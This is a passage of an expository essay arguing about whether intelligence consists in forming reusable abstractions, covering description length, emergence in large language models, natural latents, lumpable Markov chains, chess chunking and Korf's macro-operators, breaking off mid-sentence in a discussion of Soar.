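# Abstraction as the core of intelligence: the argument that intelligence is the creation of reusable higher-level descriptions

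## The claim and the terms it uses

Abstraction means describing something in a way that keeps what matters for some purpose and drops the rest, so that one description fits many particular cases. "Chair", "north" and "quadratic equation" all came about this way. Most people who study minds or build thinking machines believe that intelligence requires abstraction. Some researchers go further and argue that intelligence is the ability to form compact descriptions of the world and of action, and to reuse them on problems that nobody had in mind at the time. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes this ability as the internal use of coarse-grained descriptions across many kinds of problem. The AI researcher François Chollet, in a 2024 talk transcribed by Metacast, described it as mining experience for the pieces that repeat and recombining them.

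The argument has four steps:

1. The world repeats itself in structure. Situations that look new mostly consist of parts and relations that have occurred before.
2. A limited mind cannot treat each case afresh. It has too little time, memory and experience.
3. A description that captures what repeats makes prediction and planning cheap, and it carries over to new cases.
4. So forming and reusing such descriptions is what intelligence is.

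Steps 1 to 3 are claims about the world and the resources that computing requires, and they can be tested directly against evidence. Step 4 does not follow from them. A limited mind also needs memory and energy, but nobody concludes from this that intelligence is either of them. Step 4 also requires the assumption that abstraction is the hard part, and that once a system has the right description, the remaining searching, remembering and calculating are routine. Most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

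### The terms, on one walk home

*The Value of Abstraction* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example that can illustrate all the terms. A hiker stands in a forest at dusk, west of a river, and the camp is in a clearing just east of it. The hiker plans to cross the river and then walk to the camp. The most detailed plan would instead specify the angle of each leg and where each foot lands, and the number of possible plans multiplies with every step. Even with only four choices per step, ten steps allow about a million plans and twenty steps about a trillion. Ho and colleagues identify two requirements that grow exponentially as problems grow: the experience needed to learn how the surroundings behave, and the memory and thought needed to work out a plan. This growth is the reason for step 2 of the argument.

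"West of the river" is an abstraction that keeps only the fact about the hiker's position on which the plan depends. According to *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021), an abstraction helps predict something for a purpose and ignores information irrelevant to that purpose. The paper opens with the physicist E. T. Jaynes's principle that if a large-scale result recurs reliably, the small details that do not recur with it must be irrelevant to it. The hiker gets home every evening by different steps, so the individual steps are irrelevant to predicting the arrival. Details that are irrelevant for one purpose may matter for another, as when someone looking for mushrooms on the west bank needs to know where individual trees are.

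*Coarse-graining* is the grouping step. Thousands of spots on the west bank become one class, and the hiker then reasons only about classes. Krakauer and colleagues note that physicists do the same with a fluid when they track its mass and pressure but not the position and momentum of every molecule. *Compression* means that the description takes fewer bits. If the forest has 1,024 distinguishable spots, naming one takes 10 bits, while naming a side of the river takes 1. *Reuse* means applying the same plan again, whether from a different spot the next evening or at a different river years later. *Composition* uses rules to join known parts, such as "cross the river" and "walk to the camp", into a plan the hiker may never have carried out. In a *hierarchy*, parts contain further parts. "Return to camp" includes "cross the river", which includes "walk to the bridge", which includes single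 steps.

The hiker has simplified two different things. *State abstraction* means choosing what to ignore about the situation, such as the colour of the trees. *Action abstraction* means treating many possible sequences of steps as one unit, such as "cross the bridge", which the hiker can select with a single choice. *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, a study of people learning which responses earn rewards, gives a small example of state abstraction. A learner that tracks three two-valued features of a picture has eight states to learn about. Each feature it ignores halves that number, so a learner that tracks only two features has four.

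Action abstraction can make state abstraction easier. In an example from *From Skills to Symbols*, robots with quite different sensors and motors must fetch a key and open a lock. If each robot already has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and turning it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning: whether the robot is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key, and whether the lock is open. Better cameras or more joints make the skills harder to build, but planning still requires only those four facts. Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, warns that choosing the state abstraction first is risky, because it is easy to divide the world into classes that no workable skill can move the agent between. For example, our hiker might divide the forest into "above the cliff" and "below the cliff" but have no way down.

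### How short a description can get

The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then halts. It is written K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where x is the data, U a fixed general-purpose computer, p a program for it and |p| the program's length in bits. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program for it almost certainly just contains the whole sequence. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other pattern, and a good code compresses it to roughly 7,200 bits.

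K depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, however long the data. For short data, that amount can outweigh everything else. No program can find the shortest program for every input, so in practice people use only simpler kinds of description whose length they can compute.

Kolmogorov complexity also shows that step 1 is not trivial, because most conceivable data do not compress. There are so few short programs that at most one bit string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proves that on a large enough dataset with random labels, no classifier of bounded size does appreciably better than guessing. But when the researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, the result was much shorter than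 a plain list of the labels for most of the tables they tried and for two standard image collections. Networks designed for images even generalised on tables about things like airline delays, once the researchers had arranged the numbers as pictures. This is decent evidence that structure recurs across fields as well as within them, but it is limited to datasets that people chose to collect, presumably because they expected a pattern.

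The *description length* of data D using a hypothesis H is L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Suppose D is a table of heights and the times that objects took to fall from them. Newton's law takes a few coefficients to state, and then only the heights and the small errors in the times need to be recorded. A curve that wiggles through every point leaves no errors, but it needs as many coefficients as there are points, and it usually predicts the next drop badly. The minimum description length principle is to pick the hypothesis with the smallest total. This gives a reason to believe step 3, since the hypothesis with the smallest total has to capture the pattern in the data and leave the accidental details to L(D|H).

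The law and the errors together are enough to rebuild the table digit for digit, so the compression is *lossless*. Keeping only the law makes it *lossy*. The hiker's kind of abstraction is also lossy, since nobody can recover an exact spot from "west of the river". *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats it as an open question whether compression and abstraction differ at all. They differ at least in how they are judged, because file size is enough to rank two lossless compressors, but ranking two abstractions also requires a purpose, which determines which losses are harmless.

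Counting bits also leaves out time, because Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long the program may run. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. The rules and the starting grid are a very short description of everything that follows, and an observer with unlimited computing power needs nothing more. An observer with limited computing power does better to learn the objects that emerge on the grid, such as the moving shapes called gliders, and how they behave, even though this makes for a longer model. The paper therefore minimises description length only over programs that finish within a set time. Step 3 needs the most useful description, which may not be the shortest.

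### When storing a description pays

Suppose n programs all need the same 50-bit fragment of code. Writing it out in every program takes 50n bits, while storing it once and calling it by a 5-bit name takes 50 + 5n bits. Storing the fragment saves space only if it is reused. With one use, it takes 55 bits instead of 50, but with two it takes 60 instead of 100, and with twenty it takes 150 instead of 1,000.

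Giving a fragment of F bits a name of k bits saves space once the fragment is used more than F/(F − k) times. Here that ratio is 50/45, so two uses are enough. With a 40-bit name, it would take six. Names get longer as a library grows. Five bits can distinguish 32 entries, but a thousand entries need ten-bit names, and storing the fragment once and using it twenty times then takes 250 bits. Unused entries therefore add slightly to the length of the other names. The size of the fragment also matters. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) observe in *Atomic Units of X* that units that are too narrow take effort to put together, while units that are too broad offer few chances of reuse.

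Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, state the rule for any new unit π and any family of tasks. The cost of π, plus the total length of the solutions written with it, must be less than the total length of the solutions written without it:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

where the sums run over the tasks f, and L′ is length in the language that includes π. They add a requirement about search: some tasks that had no solution within reach of a fixed search budget must come within reach. The 50-bit fragment shows how that can happen. A blind search through all 50-bit strings has about a quadrillion candidates to try. Once the fragment has a 5-bit name, a program that uses it twice is only 10 bits long, and there are 1,024 candidates of that length. Much of the appeal of the abstraction view comes from this drop, which is far steeper than the saving in storage.

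The sum is easy because n is given, but a learner has to decide what to store before it knows n. Konidaris says the key challenge in transferring skills is predicting, from limited data, how useful a skill will be for future tasks. Cao and Yang think the problem is harder than that, because a new concept may be useful for questions that nobody could have stated without it.

### Four claims of rising strength

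People who write about abstraction and intelligence tend not to distinguish four claims: that abstraction helps intelligence, that intelligence requires it, that intelligence consists of it, and that it can be used to measure intelligence. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the next.

Whether abstraction helps can be tested by comparing how the same learner does on the same tasks with and without it. The results are mixed. Konidaris cites evidence that badly chosen skills slow learning down, and Ho and colleagues note that what an agent carries over from an old task can hurt on a new one. In *Exploring the limits of hierarchical world models in reinforcement learning*, an agent that planned with abstract actions did not outperform a version without the hierarchy in any environment tried. These results rule out the claim that abstraction always helps, but not the claim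 that good abstraction helps, which is empty if "good" only means "helpful". Abel (2020) addresses this problem in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* by requiring that an abstraction still allow near-optimal behaviour, be easy to learn, and reduce the time spent on planning or learning. The third requirement is the benefit itself, but the first two are separate from it, so a theory can use them to make testable predictions about which abstractions will help.

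Konidaris is the clearest defender of *necessity*. People did the abstracting for AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, by giving it the board as an eight-by-eight array and its options as a list of legal moves. A robot has only camera images and joints to work with, and three boards in the same position can look entirely different to it. It has to build something like AlphaZero's array for itself, and then do the same for juggling and for booking flights. A system that handled that range of problems without forming abstractions would refute him. Simple creatures are partial counterexamples. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, grants the roboticist Rodney Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts, provided the creature's senses respond to the right properties, but he thinks there is a limit to how far this goes. Neural networks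 that learn video games straight from the pixels look like better counterexamples. Konidaris answers that their layers form compact representations, and that this probably explains part of their success. He may well be right, but he could say the same about any system that succeeds, unless someone specifies beforehand what a network without abstractions would look like and then examines the network to check.

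If intelligence *consists in* abstraction, then abstraction must be sufficient for intelligence, or nearly so, as well as necessary. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on a series of puzzle tests, comes close to this view when it contrasts genuine intelligence, which discovers compressed representations, with approximating the results through search. A system that formed excellent abstractions but could not choose sensibly among them would count against the claim, and so would one that solved hard, unfamiliar problems mainly by searching. The rival view is that abstraction is one ingredient of many. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) includes representing the world at the right level of abstraction among seventeen provisional candidates for what general intelligence needs, and Cao and Yang list abstraction alongside association, analogy, composition and concept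 creation. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "intelligence", because anyone who judges intelligence by results will call the successful searcher intelligent, and no experiment will change that. The rest is testable. If the claim is right and two systems score equally today, the score of the one with better abstractions should fall less when the problems change.

Using abstraction as a *measure* of intelligence does not strictly depend on any of this, since a column of mercury measures temperature without being temperature. In practice, though, this is the most demanding version of the claim, because it requires a score. The score should predict success on new problems of other kinds, be hard to raise by memorising or brute force, and reflect the right sort of abstraction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separates perceptual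 abstraction from the conceptual abstraction of science and mathematics, which forms general ideas detached from sensory input. It places visual puzzles much closer to the perceptual end and concludes that success on them should not be treated as general ability. Scoring by description length instead of puzzles would still involve a choice, that of a compressor, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

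## Intelligence as coarse-graining: the argument of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell work at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They wrote *Large Language Models and Emergence* partly because AI researchers had borrowed the word "emergence" from physics and changed its meaning. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei called an ability of such models "emergent" if small models lacked it and large ones had it. In three-digit addition, for example, Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Other researchers found that some of these jumps become gradual improvements under a more continuous score.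 Krakauer and colleagues want to know whether the network has reorganised itself internally so that a shorter description of it now works. Whether its scores jump hardly matters to them.

### What emergence means in physics

An engineer can design a bridge without quantum mechanics, although its steel is made of quantum particles. The loads and stresses *screen off* the particles, which means that knowing what each particle is doing would not improve a prediction of the bridge's behaviour already based on the loads and stresses. Krakauer and colleagues call a set of rules for such large-scale variables an *effective theory*. Their minimum condition for emergence is a coarse-graining that shortens the description and still allows prediction, even if the prediction is imperfect. For example, economists have a workable theory of recessions that uses unemployment and interest rates without tracking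 every worker.

They then list five conditions, of which at least some should hold:

- Scaling: adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition, and its new state calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed representations and itself uses them to work more accurately or more cheaply.
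- Novel bases: the system finds a small "alphabet" of components from which it can rebuild a large variety of data.
- Generalization: abilities that arose on one task help with different ones. The brain's spatial maps, for example, also process information that has nothing to do with space.

"At least some" is a loose standard that even boiling water would meet, so the list is more useful as a guide to evidence. As a neural network grows, its error on new data may fall, rise and then fall again. Some researchers have called this emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues disagree because ordinary polynomial regression can show the same pattern. They find stronger evidence in then-unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical structure of a network's weights changes form just where the error peaks. Krakauer and colleagues accept this as an emergent capability because the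 change in performance comes with a change in internal organisation.

### Knowledge in and knowledge out

Krakauer and colleagues use "knowledge-out" emergence to describe simple, nearly identical parts that follow simple rules and produce rich behaviour. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, though nobody designed its atoms to do that. Organisms, brains, economies and LLMs are "knowledge-in" systems, which extract structure from a complex environment and adjust each of their parts individually as they do so.

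When a knowledge-in system does something impressive, the complexity may have come from outside the system. In the extreme case, a network could predict well without any coarse-grained model by acquiring an internal counterpart for every external detail. Sudden success does not rule this out, since a program may fail completely until someone writes its last loop. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell add that claims of emergence are weaker the more information about the world language already contains. If text is a nearly complete, compressed description of the world, people did much of the compressing before training began.

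None of this shows that LLMs lack emergence. The human brain is also a knowledge-in system, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell consider human intelligence truly emergent. But it does mean that test scores cannot establish whether LLMs have emergence, so researchers have to look inside the network. In 2025 there was little evidence of that kind. One candidate was Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, but they doubted that even its internal model of the board was compact.

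### From capability to intelligence

A pocket calculator contains several efficient methods, such as the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a sum of powers, and CORDIC, which computes sines and cosines by shifting and adding digits. Each method works for an unlimited number of inputs. Krakauer and colleagues still deny that the calculator is intelligent, because it cannot draw an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one to a new task.

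Their contrasting example is the inverse square law. Newton's law for the gravitational force between two masses and Coulomb's law for the electric force between two charges are

F = G m₁m₂ / r²  and  F = k q₁q₂ / r²

where r is the distance between the two bodies. Putting charges in place of masses and changing the constant turns one law into the other (apart from the direction of the force, since like charges repel). The intensity of sound from a small source also falls with the square of the distance, because the same energy spreads over a sphere whose area grows as r². A student who has understood one of these cases needs only a small change to get the next.

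Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell define emergent intelligence as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". An emergent capability is narrower, requiring good performance on some task and a coarse-grained representation behind it that need not be useful elsewhere. Adding capabilities one by one is doing "more with more", while a gifted mathematician, who is usually rather poor at mental arithmetic, does "more with less". The authors' slogan "less is more" plays on the physicist Philip Anderson's "more is different", the classic statement of emergence.

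Their best evidence that short descriptions are powerful is an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of arbitrary pairings between symbols. After long trial and error, neural activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, took on a structure that encoded which set currently applied. In people who heard the rule in words, the same structure formed within minutes. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, nobody had yet shown this in an LLM. Instructions plainly change how LLMs behave, so the claim must be about changes in their internal representations.

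Their evidence against LLMs is weaker. They cite researchers at the AI company Anthropic, who needed an enormous causal graph to describe how a model reaches even simple answers. But the size of such a graph depends partly on the units researchers use to describe the network, and a neuron-by-neuron account of a mathematician proving a theorem would also be enormous.

### When a coarse description is valid

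The theory of Markov chains offers an exact test of whether a coarse description can stand on its own. A Markov chain jumps between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a chain has four states, and we put states 1 and 2 into group A and states 3 and 4 into group B:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | Total to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
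| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

States 1 and 2 lead to group B in different ways, but the total is the same: 0.1 + 0.2 from state 1 and 0.3 + 0 from state 2. States 3 and 4 both return to group A with probability 0.4. Someone who sees only the groups can therefore use a smaller matrix:

| From | to A | to B |
|---|---|---|
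| A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Mathematicians call such a chain *lumpable*. The general condition is that any two states in the same group have the same total probability of moving into each group. The small matrix then predicts the future sequence of groups as well as the full matrix does, although it leaves out which state within a group the chain is in.

If the row for state 2 is changed to 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.0, the chain leaves group A with probability 0.3 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2, so no single probability is right for the group. If the two states are equally likely, the chance of leaving is 0.4. If the chain then stays in A for a step, state 1 becomes more likely than state 2, and the chance of leaving falls to about 0.38. Knowing which groups the chain was in earlier therefore helps predict the next group, even when the present group is known.

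Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use lumpability to explain what makes software partly independent of hardware. When a computer executes c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the states of individual electrons in the transistors. They call a coarse level closed if knowing the fine details would not improve predictions of the level's future made from the level itself. They prove that a system has closed levels exactly when its "causal states", which group all histories that lead to the same forecast, are lumpable whatever the starting conditions. In the chain above, the causal states are the four states.

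A description can be closed without being useful. Putting all four states into one group passes the test, because the chain stays in that group with probability 1. Rosas and colleagues give a similar example, in which a variable that is pure noise counts as a closed level even though nothing interesting happens there.

### Does the right grouping lie in the world?

*Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Topos Institute slides by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that very different minds will converge on roughly the same ones.

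Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this into a theorem. Take two separate parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two distant chunks of a gas at equilibrium. A *latent* Λ is a hidden variable that someone uses to explain them. It is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
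- Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Either part is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of the gas nearly meets both conditions. Measuring either chunk gives the temperature, and once we know it, the positions of molecules in one chunk don't help predict those in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them differently. Bob may use any hidden variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain of computing her variable from Bob's if and only if hers is a natural latent. Bob's variable must contain any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy means that Alice's variable is part of that shared information. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be certain only if hers is computable from each of them alone. The result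 still holds with small errors, which matters because interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

This test differs from lumpability. In the four-state chain, the group label is not a natural latent between the present state and a later one, because the chain changes group every few steps. If the chance of changing group were only one in 10,000 per step, the chain would have about a 99.5% chance of still being in the same group after fifty steps, and which of the group's two states it started from would have almost no effect on its current state. The label would then be approximately natural. Wentworth and Lorell list this kind of separation between fast and slow changes among their examples.

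They also say that natural latents do not always exist. How often the world contains them is an empirical question, and on this the essay *An Ontology of Representations* disagrees with Wentworth. It accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows nature to be divided up in advance. Even for a gas, the physicist has to choose how to divide the range of possible positions and velocities into cells before counting states, and the entropy depends on that choice. A gas of molecules and a gas of photons can also have the same temperature, though they have little in common microscopically. And since all the data that AI systems learn from come from human instruments and interests, their agreement with each other and with us may reflect this shared source.

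The objection about shared data is a good one, and comparing models trained on similar photographs and text cannot answer it. The objection about cells is less damaging, because changing their size, as long as they stay small, mostly adds a constant to the entropy and leaves the temperature the same.

Another objection, from the comments on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, is that people sailing the same ocean can form different concepts because they have different tools. Traditional Polynesian navigators track their progress by the position of a third island, which may be imaginary, relative to the stars. Western anthropologists, who were used to maps, struggled to understand this method, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge. In reply to a similar objection, Wentworth said that people's needs determine which natural abstractions they use,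 so a tribe on a tropical island may have no concept of snow. But he thinks the available abstractions are discrete rather than continuous, so two people who both have the concept of snow will not have slightly different ones.

The four-state chain shows how both sides can be partly right. There are fifteen ways to group four states, but only three are lumpable under the original matrix: each state on its own, all four together, and the pairs A and B. The other twelve fail regardless of anyone's purpose. Choosing among the three does depend on purpose, and someone who wins money whenever the chain visits state 3 should keep all four states separate. Purpose also determines how much error is tolerable. In the altered chain, where the chance of leaving A is 0.3 or 0.5, using 0.4 may be accurate enough for a casual forecast but lead to heavy losses for a casino.

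### Does intelligence have to be economical?

Krakauer and colleagues require that an intelligent system use coarse-grainings and that it solve problems quickly, with few ideas and little energy. A system could meet one of these requirements without the other. Energy is the least convincing part of the definition, because including it means that moving a program to a more efficient chip would make the program more intelligent.

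Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, uses a formula from probability theory to show why a limited mind cannot treat every case as new. An agent learns what follows from a situation by encountering it repeatedly, but raw observations almost never repeat. After T observations drawn at random from N equally likely possibilities, the chance of any repetition is about 1 − exp(−T²/2N). A ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so someone who saw thirty random ones every second for eighty years would have about a two in a billion chance of seeing any image twice. Grouping observations solves this problem, which remains even though real images are far from random.

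Li also derives a limit from the minimum heat that erasing a bit must release. This limit is very generous, since the brain's power of around 20 watts would allow nearly 10²² erasures a second. Lack of experience is therefore a much more pressing reason for a mind to abstract than this physical limit, and an agent with more experience and memory can use coarser or finer groupings as it chooses.

Krakauer and colleagues grant that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative, and they expect LLMs to be very useful on problems that need one. On their view, a machine that could solve any new problem, but only with enormous resources, would be capable without being intelligent. In practice, such a machine could hardly rely on brute force alone, because it could not look up answers to problems that nobody had met before, and blind search grows exponentially with the length of the solution.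 It would have to find structure somewhere. If it did, and still used a thousand times as much energy as a person, I see little reason beyond stipulation to call it unintelligent. Solving problems with few resources is good evidence that a system is using abstractions, and humans need abstractions because their resources are limited. When Krakauer and colleagues call compact solutions the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species", they are making a claim about people.

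In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell that their standard would exclude most human thinking. Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had already read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting up his army and sending it along several roads. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution when nobody mentioned a connection, but in another, everyone solved the problem after the experimenters told them to use the story.

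Kilov also cites evidence that expertise is narrow. Expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to arbitrary rule changes, and expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law. He concludes that experts seem flexible mainly because they have stored so many specific patterns. On this view, a machine made of millions of specialised modules, an "archipelago of experts", should also count as generally intelligent. He suggests that scientists who make repeated breakthroughs may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin twenty times, he says, about ten will get fifteen or more heads. The correct number is about 200, which helps his case, but the example shows only that luck could produce such careers.

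The tumour experiment supports both sides. People rarely noticed the analogy unprompted, as Kilov says, but with a hint they could apply it to a completely different subject, which a set of isolated modules could not do. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is a case of emergent intelligence and claims only that such cases are rare. The real test of his archipelago of modules would be a problem that none of them covers. If the modules could not learn to handle it and an ordinary person could, the machine would lack an ability that most people have, even if they seldom use it.

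AI progress in 2026 has made the disagreement more pressing. *Proofs and reasons*, a Santa Fe Institute report on a working group about how people understand proofs, quotes co-organiser Simon DeDeo as saying that machines now prove theorems once considered "at the absolute outer edge of human possibility". In August, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) featured Mitchell on why AI does not think or reason like humans and on better ways to measure machine cognition. In November, David Krakauer and Christopher Kempes discussed the future of science in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), which answers the question of whether scientists have anything left to do: "More than ever".

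Under the 2025 definition, even a proof of a famous conjecture shows only that a model has a capability, until someone finds out how the model produced it. If researchers found a modest stock of concepts inside the model that it reused across many problems, it would count as intelligent. If they found a vast collection of unrelated tricks, an unintelligent system would have succeeded at mathematics, which is Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's own example of work that takes more than an assemblage of calculators. Written notes, such as the symbolic ones that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made during the ARC-AGI tests, are easier to inspect than a network's insides, though, like the symbols a mathematician writes on a page, they are not strictly internal.

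## Chunks and macro-operators: stored sequences in chess, puzzles and Soar

Half a century ago, psychologists tried to measure expert chess players' stock of concepts. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but better ones. Masters could also look at an unfamiliar position for five seconds and then put nearly every piece back in place.

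### What a chess master remembers

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt as much of it as possible on an empty board. In middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the researchers arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. So a better general memory couldn't explain the master's results.

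Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, as single items. To find the boundaries between chunks, they timed the gaps between placements. Pieces that a player placed within two seconds of each other tended to stand side by side, defend each other or share a colour. Pairs with a longer pause between them had these relations little more often than expected by chance. In a second task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, and the pieces they placed after a single glance had much the same relations as those placed in quick succession from memory. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 contained a chain of pawns, a castled king or a cluster of pieces of one colour.

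The master recalled more chunks than the beginner, 7.7 against 5.3 on average, contrary to the prediction that everyone can hold the same number. The master's first chunk was also larger, as predicted, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might organise chunks into bigger groups, or might fill gaps by working out where pieces usually stand.

Chase and Simon had tested only one player at each level, and their master was out of practice. Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet later revised the theory, proposing that masters also have *templates*, which are large patterns with a fixed core and slots for details that vary from game to game. Later tests fitted the revised theory better. Players usually recalled no more than three chunks, and when masters set up positions on a computer screen, some of their chunks were very large.

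Experts also keep a slight but robust advantage on random positions, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*. This corrects the 1973 result but barely weakens the theory, because a master knows some 50,000 chunks by the usual estimate, and a few of them will appear on a random board by chance.

Players remember mirror-image chess positions less well than normal ones, which suggests that each chunk is tied to particular squares. The same pawn chain would then be stored as separate chunks for the left and right of the board. Chess skill does seem to depend on stored, compressed descriptions, but there are tens of thousands of them and most are narrow, so they are closer to Kilov's archipelago of experts than to the inverse square law.

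### A table that replaces search

On some puzzles, stored sequences of moves can eliminate search altogether. A Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, and Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, calculated that a blind search at a million twists a second would take 700,000 years on average. Measuring progress doesn't help much either. Korf worked out the exact distance from the solution for all 3.7 million arrangements of a 2×2×2 cube, then tested four natural measures of progress, such as the number of pieces already in place. None identified arrangements even one move closer to the solution than average. A solver also can't place the pieces one by one and leave them alone, because placing the next piece generally means moving earlier ones.

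A *macro-operator*, or macro, is a sequence of moves that a program treats as a single move. Each of Korf's macros brings one more piece to its goal position. It may disturb the pieces already in place, as long as it restores them by the end. Korf arranged the macros in a table with a column for each piece, in the order of solving, and a row for each position where that piece might be. The program finds the first piece, looks up the macro for its current position, applies it and goes on to the next piece. The program doesn't search, because it never has to choose between alternatives.

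The table is small because it replaces a product with a sum. In the Eight Puzzle, eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one empty square. The program first brings the empty square home from any of nine places, then tile 1 from any of the remaining eight, and so on up to tile 6, after which the last two tiles must be right. The number of solvable arrangements is

9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440

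but the number of table entries is only

9 + 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 = 42

Seven of these entries require no moves, because the piece is already home, which leaves 35 macros. The full Rubik's Cube needs 238.

To fill the table, the program applies sequences of moves to the solved puzzle and checks which pieces are still in place. If the first four pieces are in place and the fifth is not, the sequence belongs in the fifth piece's column. To find the row, the program runs the sequence backwards from the solved puzzle. The row is the position where the fifth piece ends up, because the original sequence will move the piece from there back to its solved position.

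Combining pairs of sequences halves the depth of this search. If two different sequences carry the first four pieces to the same places, then doing one and undoing the other returns those four pieces to their solved positions. Two four-move sequences can therefore form an eight-move macro. In 1985, the program filled the whole table for the cube in under 15 minutes on a VAX minicomputer. Korf shows that learning a complete table takes about as long as solving a single arrangement by searching through the same series of subgoals.

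All this depends on how the program describes the puzzle. It must be possible to solve the pieces in an order where the effect of each move on a piece depends only on that piece and the ones before it. The Eight Puzzle meets this condition if the description lists where each tile is, but not if it lists which tile is on each square, even though both lists contain the same information. The puzzle supports the assumption behind step 4 of the argument, that once a system has the right description, the rest is routine. But Korf chose the description himself and left only the routine part to the program.

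The resulting solutions are long, averaging 86 moves on the cube. That is fewer than the 125 Korf found in an informal survey of ten people, but researchers have since shown that no arrangement needs more than 20. Korf (1997) later looked for the shortest solutions instead. The table is also useless on any other puzzle. By the standard of Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, it is a capability, like the methods inside a calculator. Only the procedure for building tables carries over, and Korf also used it on the Fifteen Puzzle and the Towers of Hanoi.

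### How Soar turns a solved problem into a rule

Korf's program prepares for every arrangement in advance, which is impossible outside small, closed worlds. Soar, a program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom designed as a basis for general intelligence, learns from the problems it works on. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules. When the rules don't determine what to do next, Soar reaches an *impasse* and creates a subgoal to resolve it, usually by searching. It then writes a new rule, also called a chunk, that produces the result directly next time.

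Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give a schematic example. Soar knows six facts, A to F, when it gets stuck. One rule derives G from A and B. Two others derive H and I from C, D, E and F, and a fourth derives J from H and I, which resolves the impasse. Soar then traces J back to H and I, and those back to C, D, E and F. Since G played no part, A and B drop out, and the new rule is

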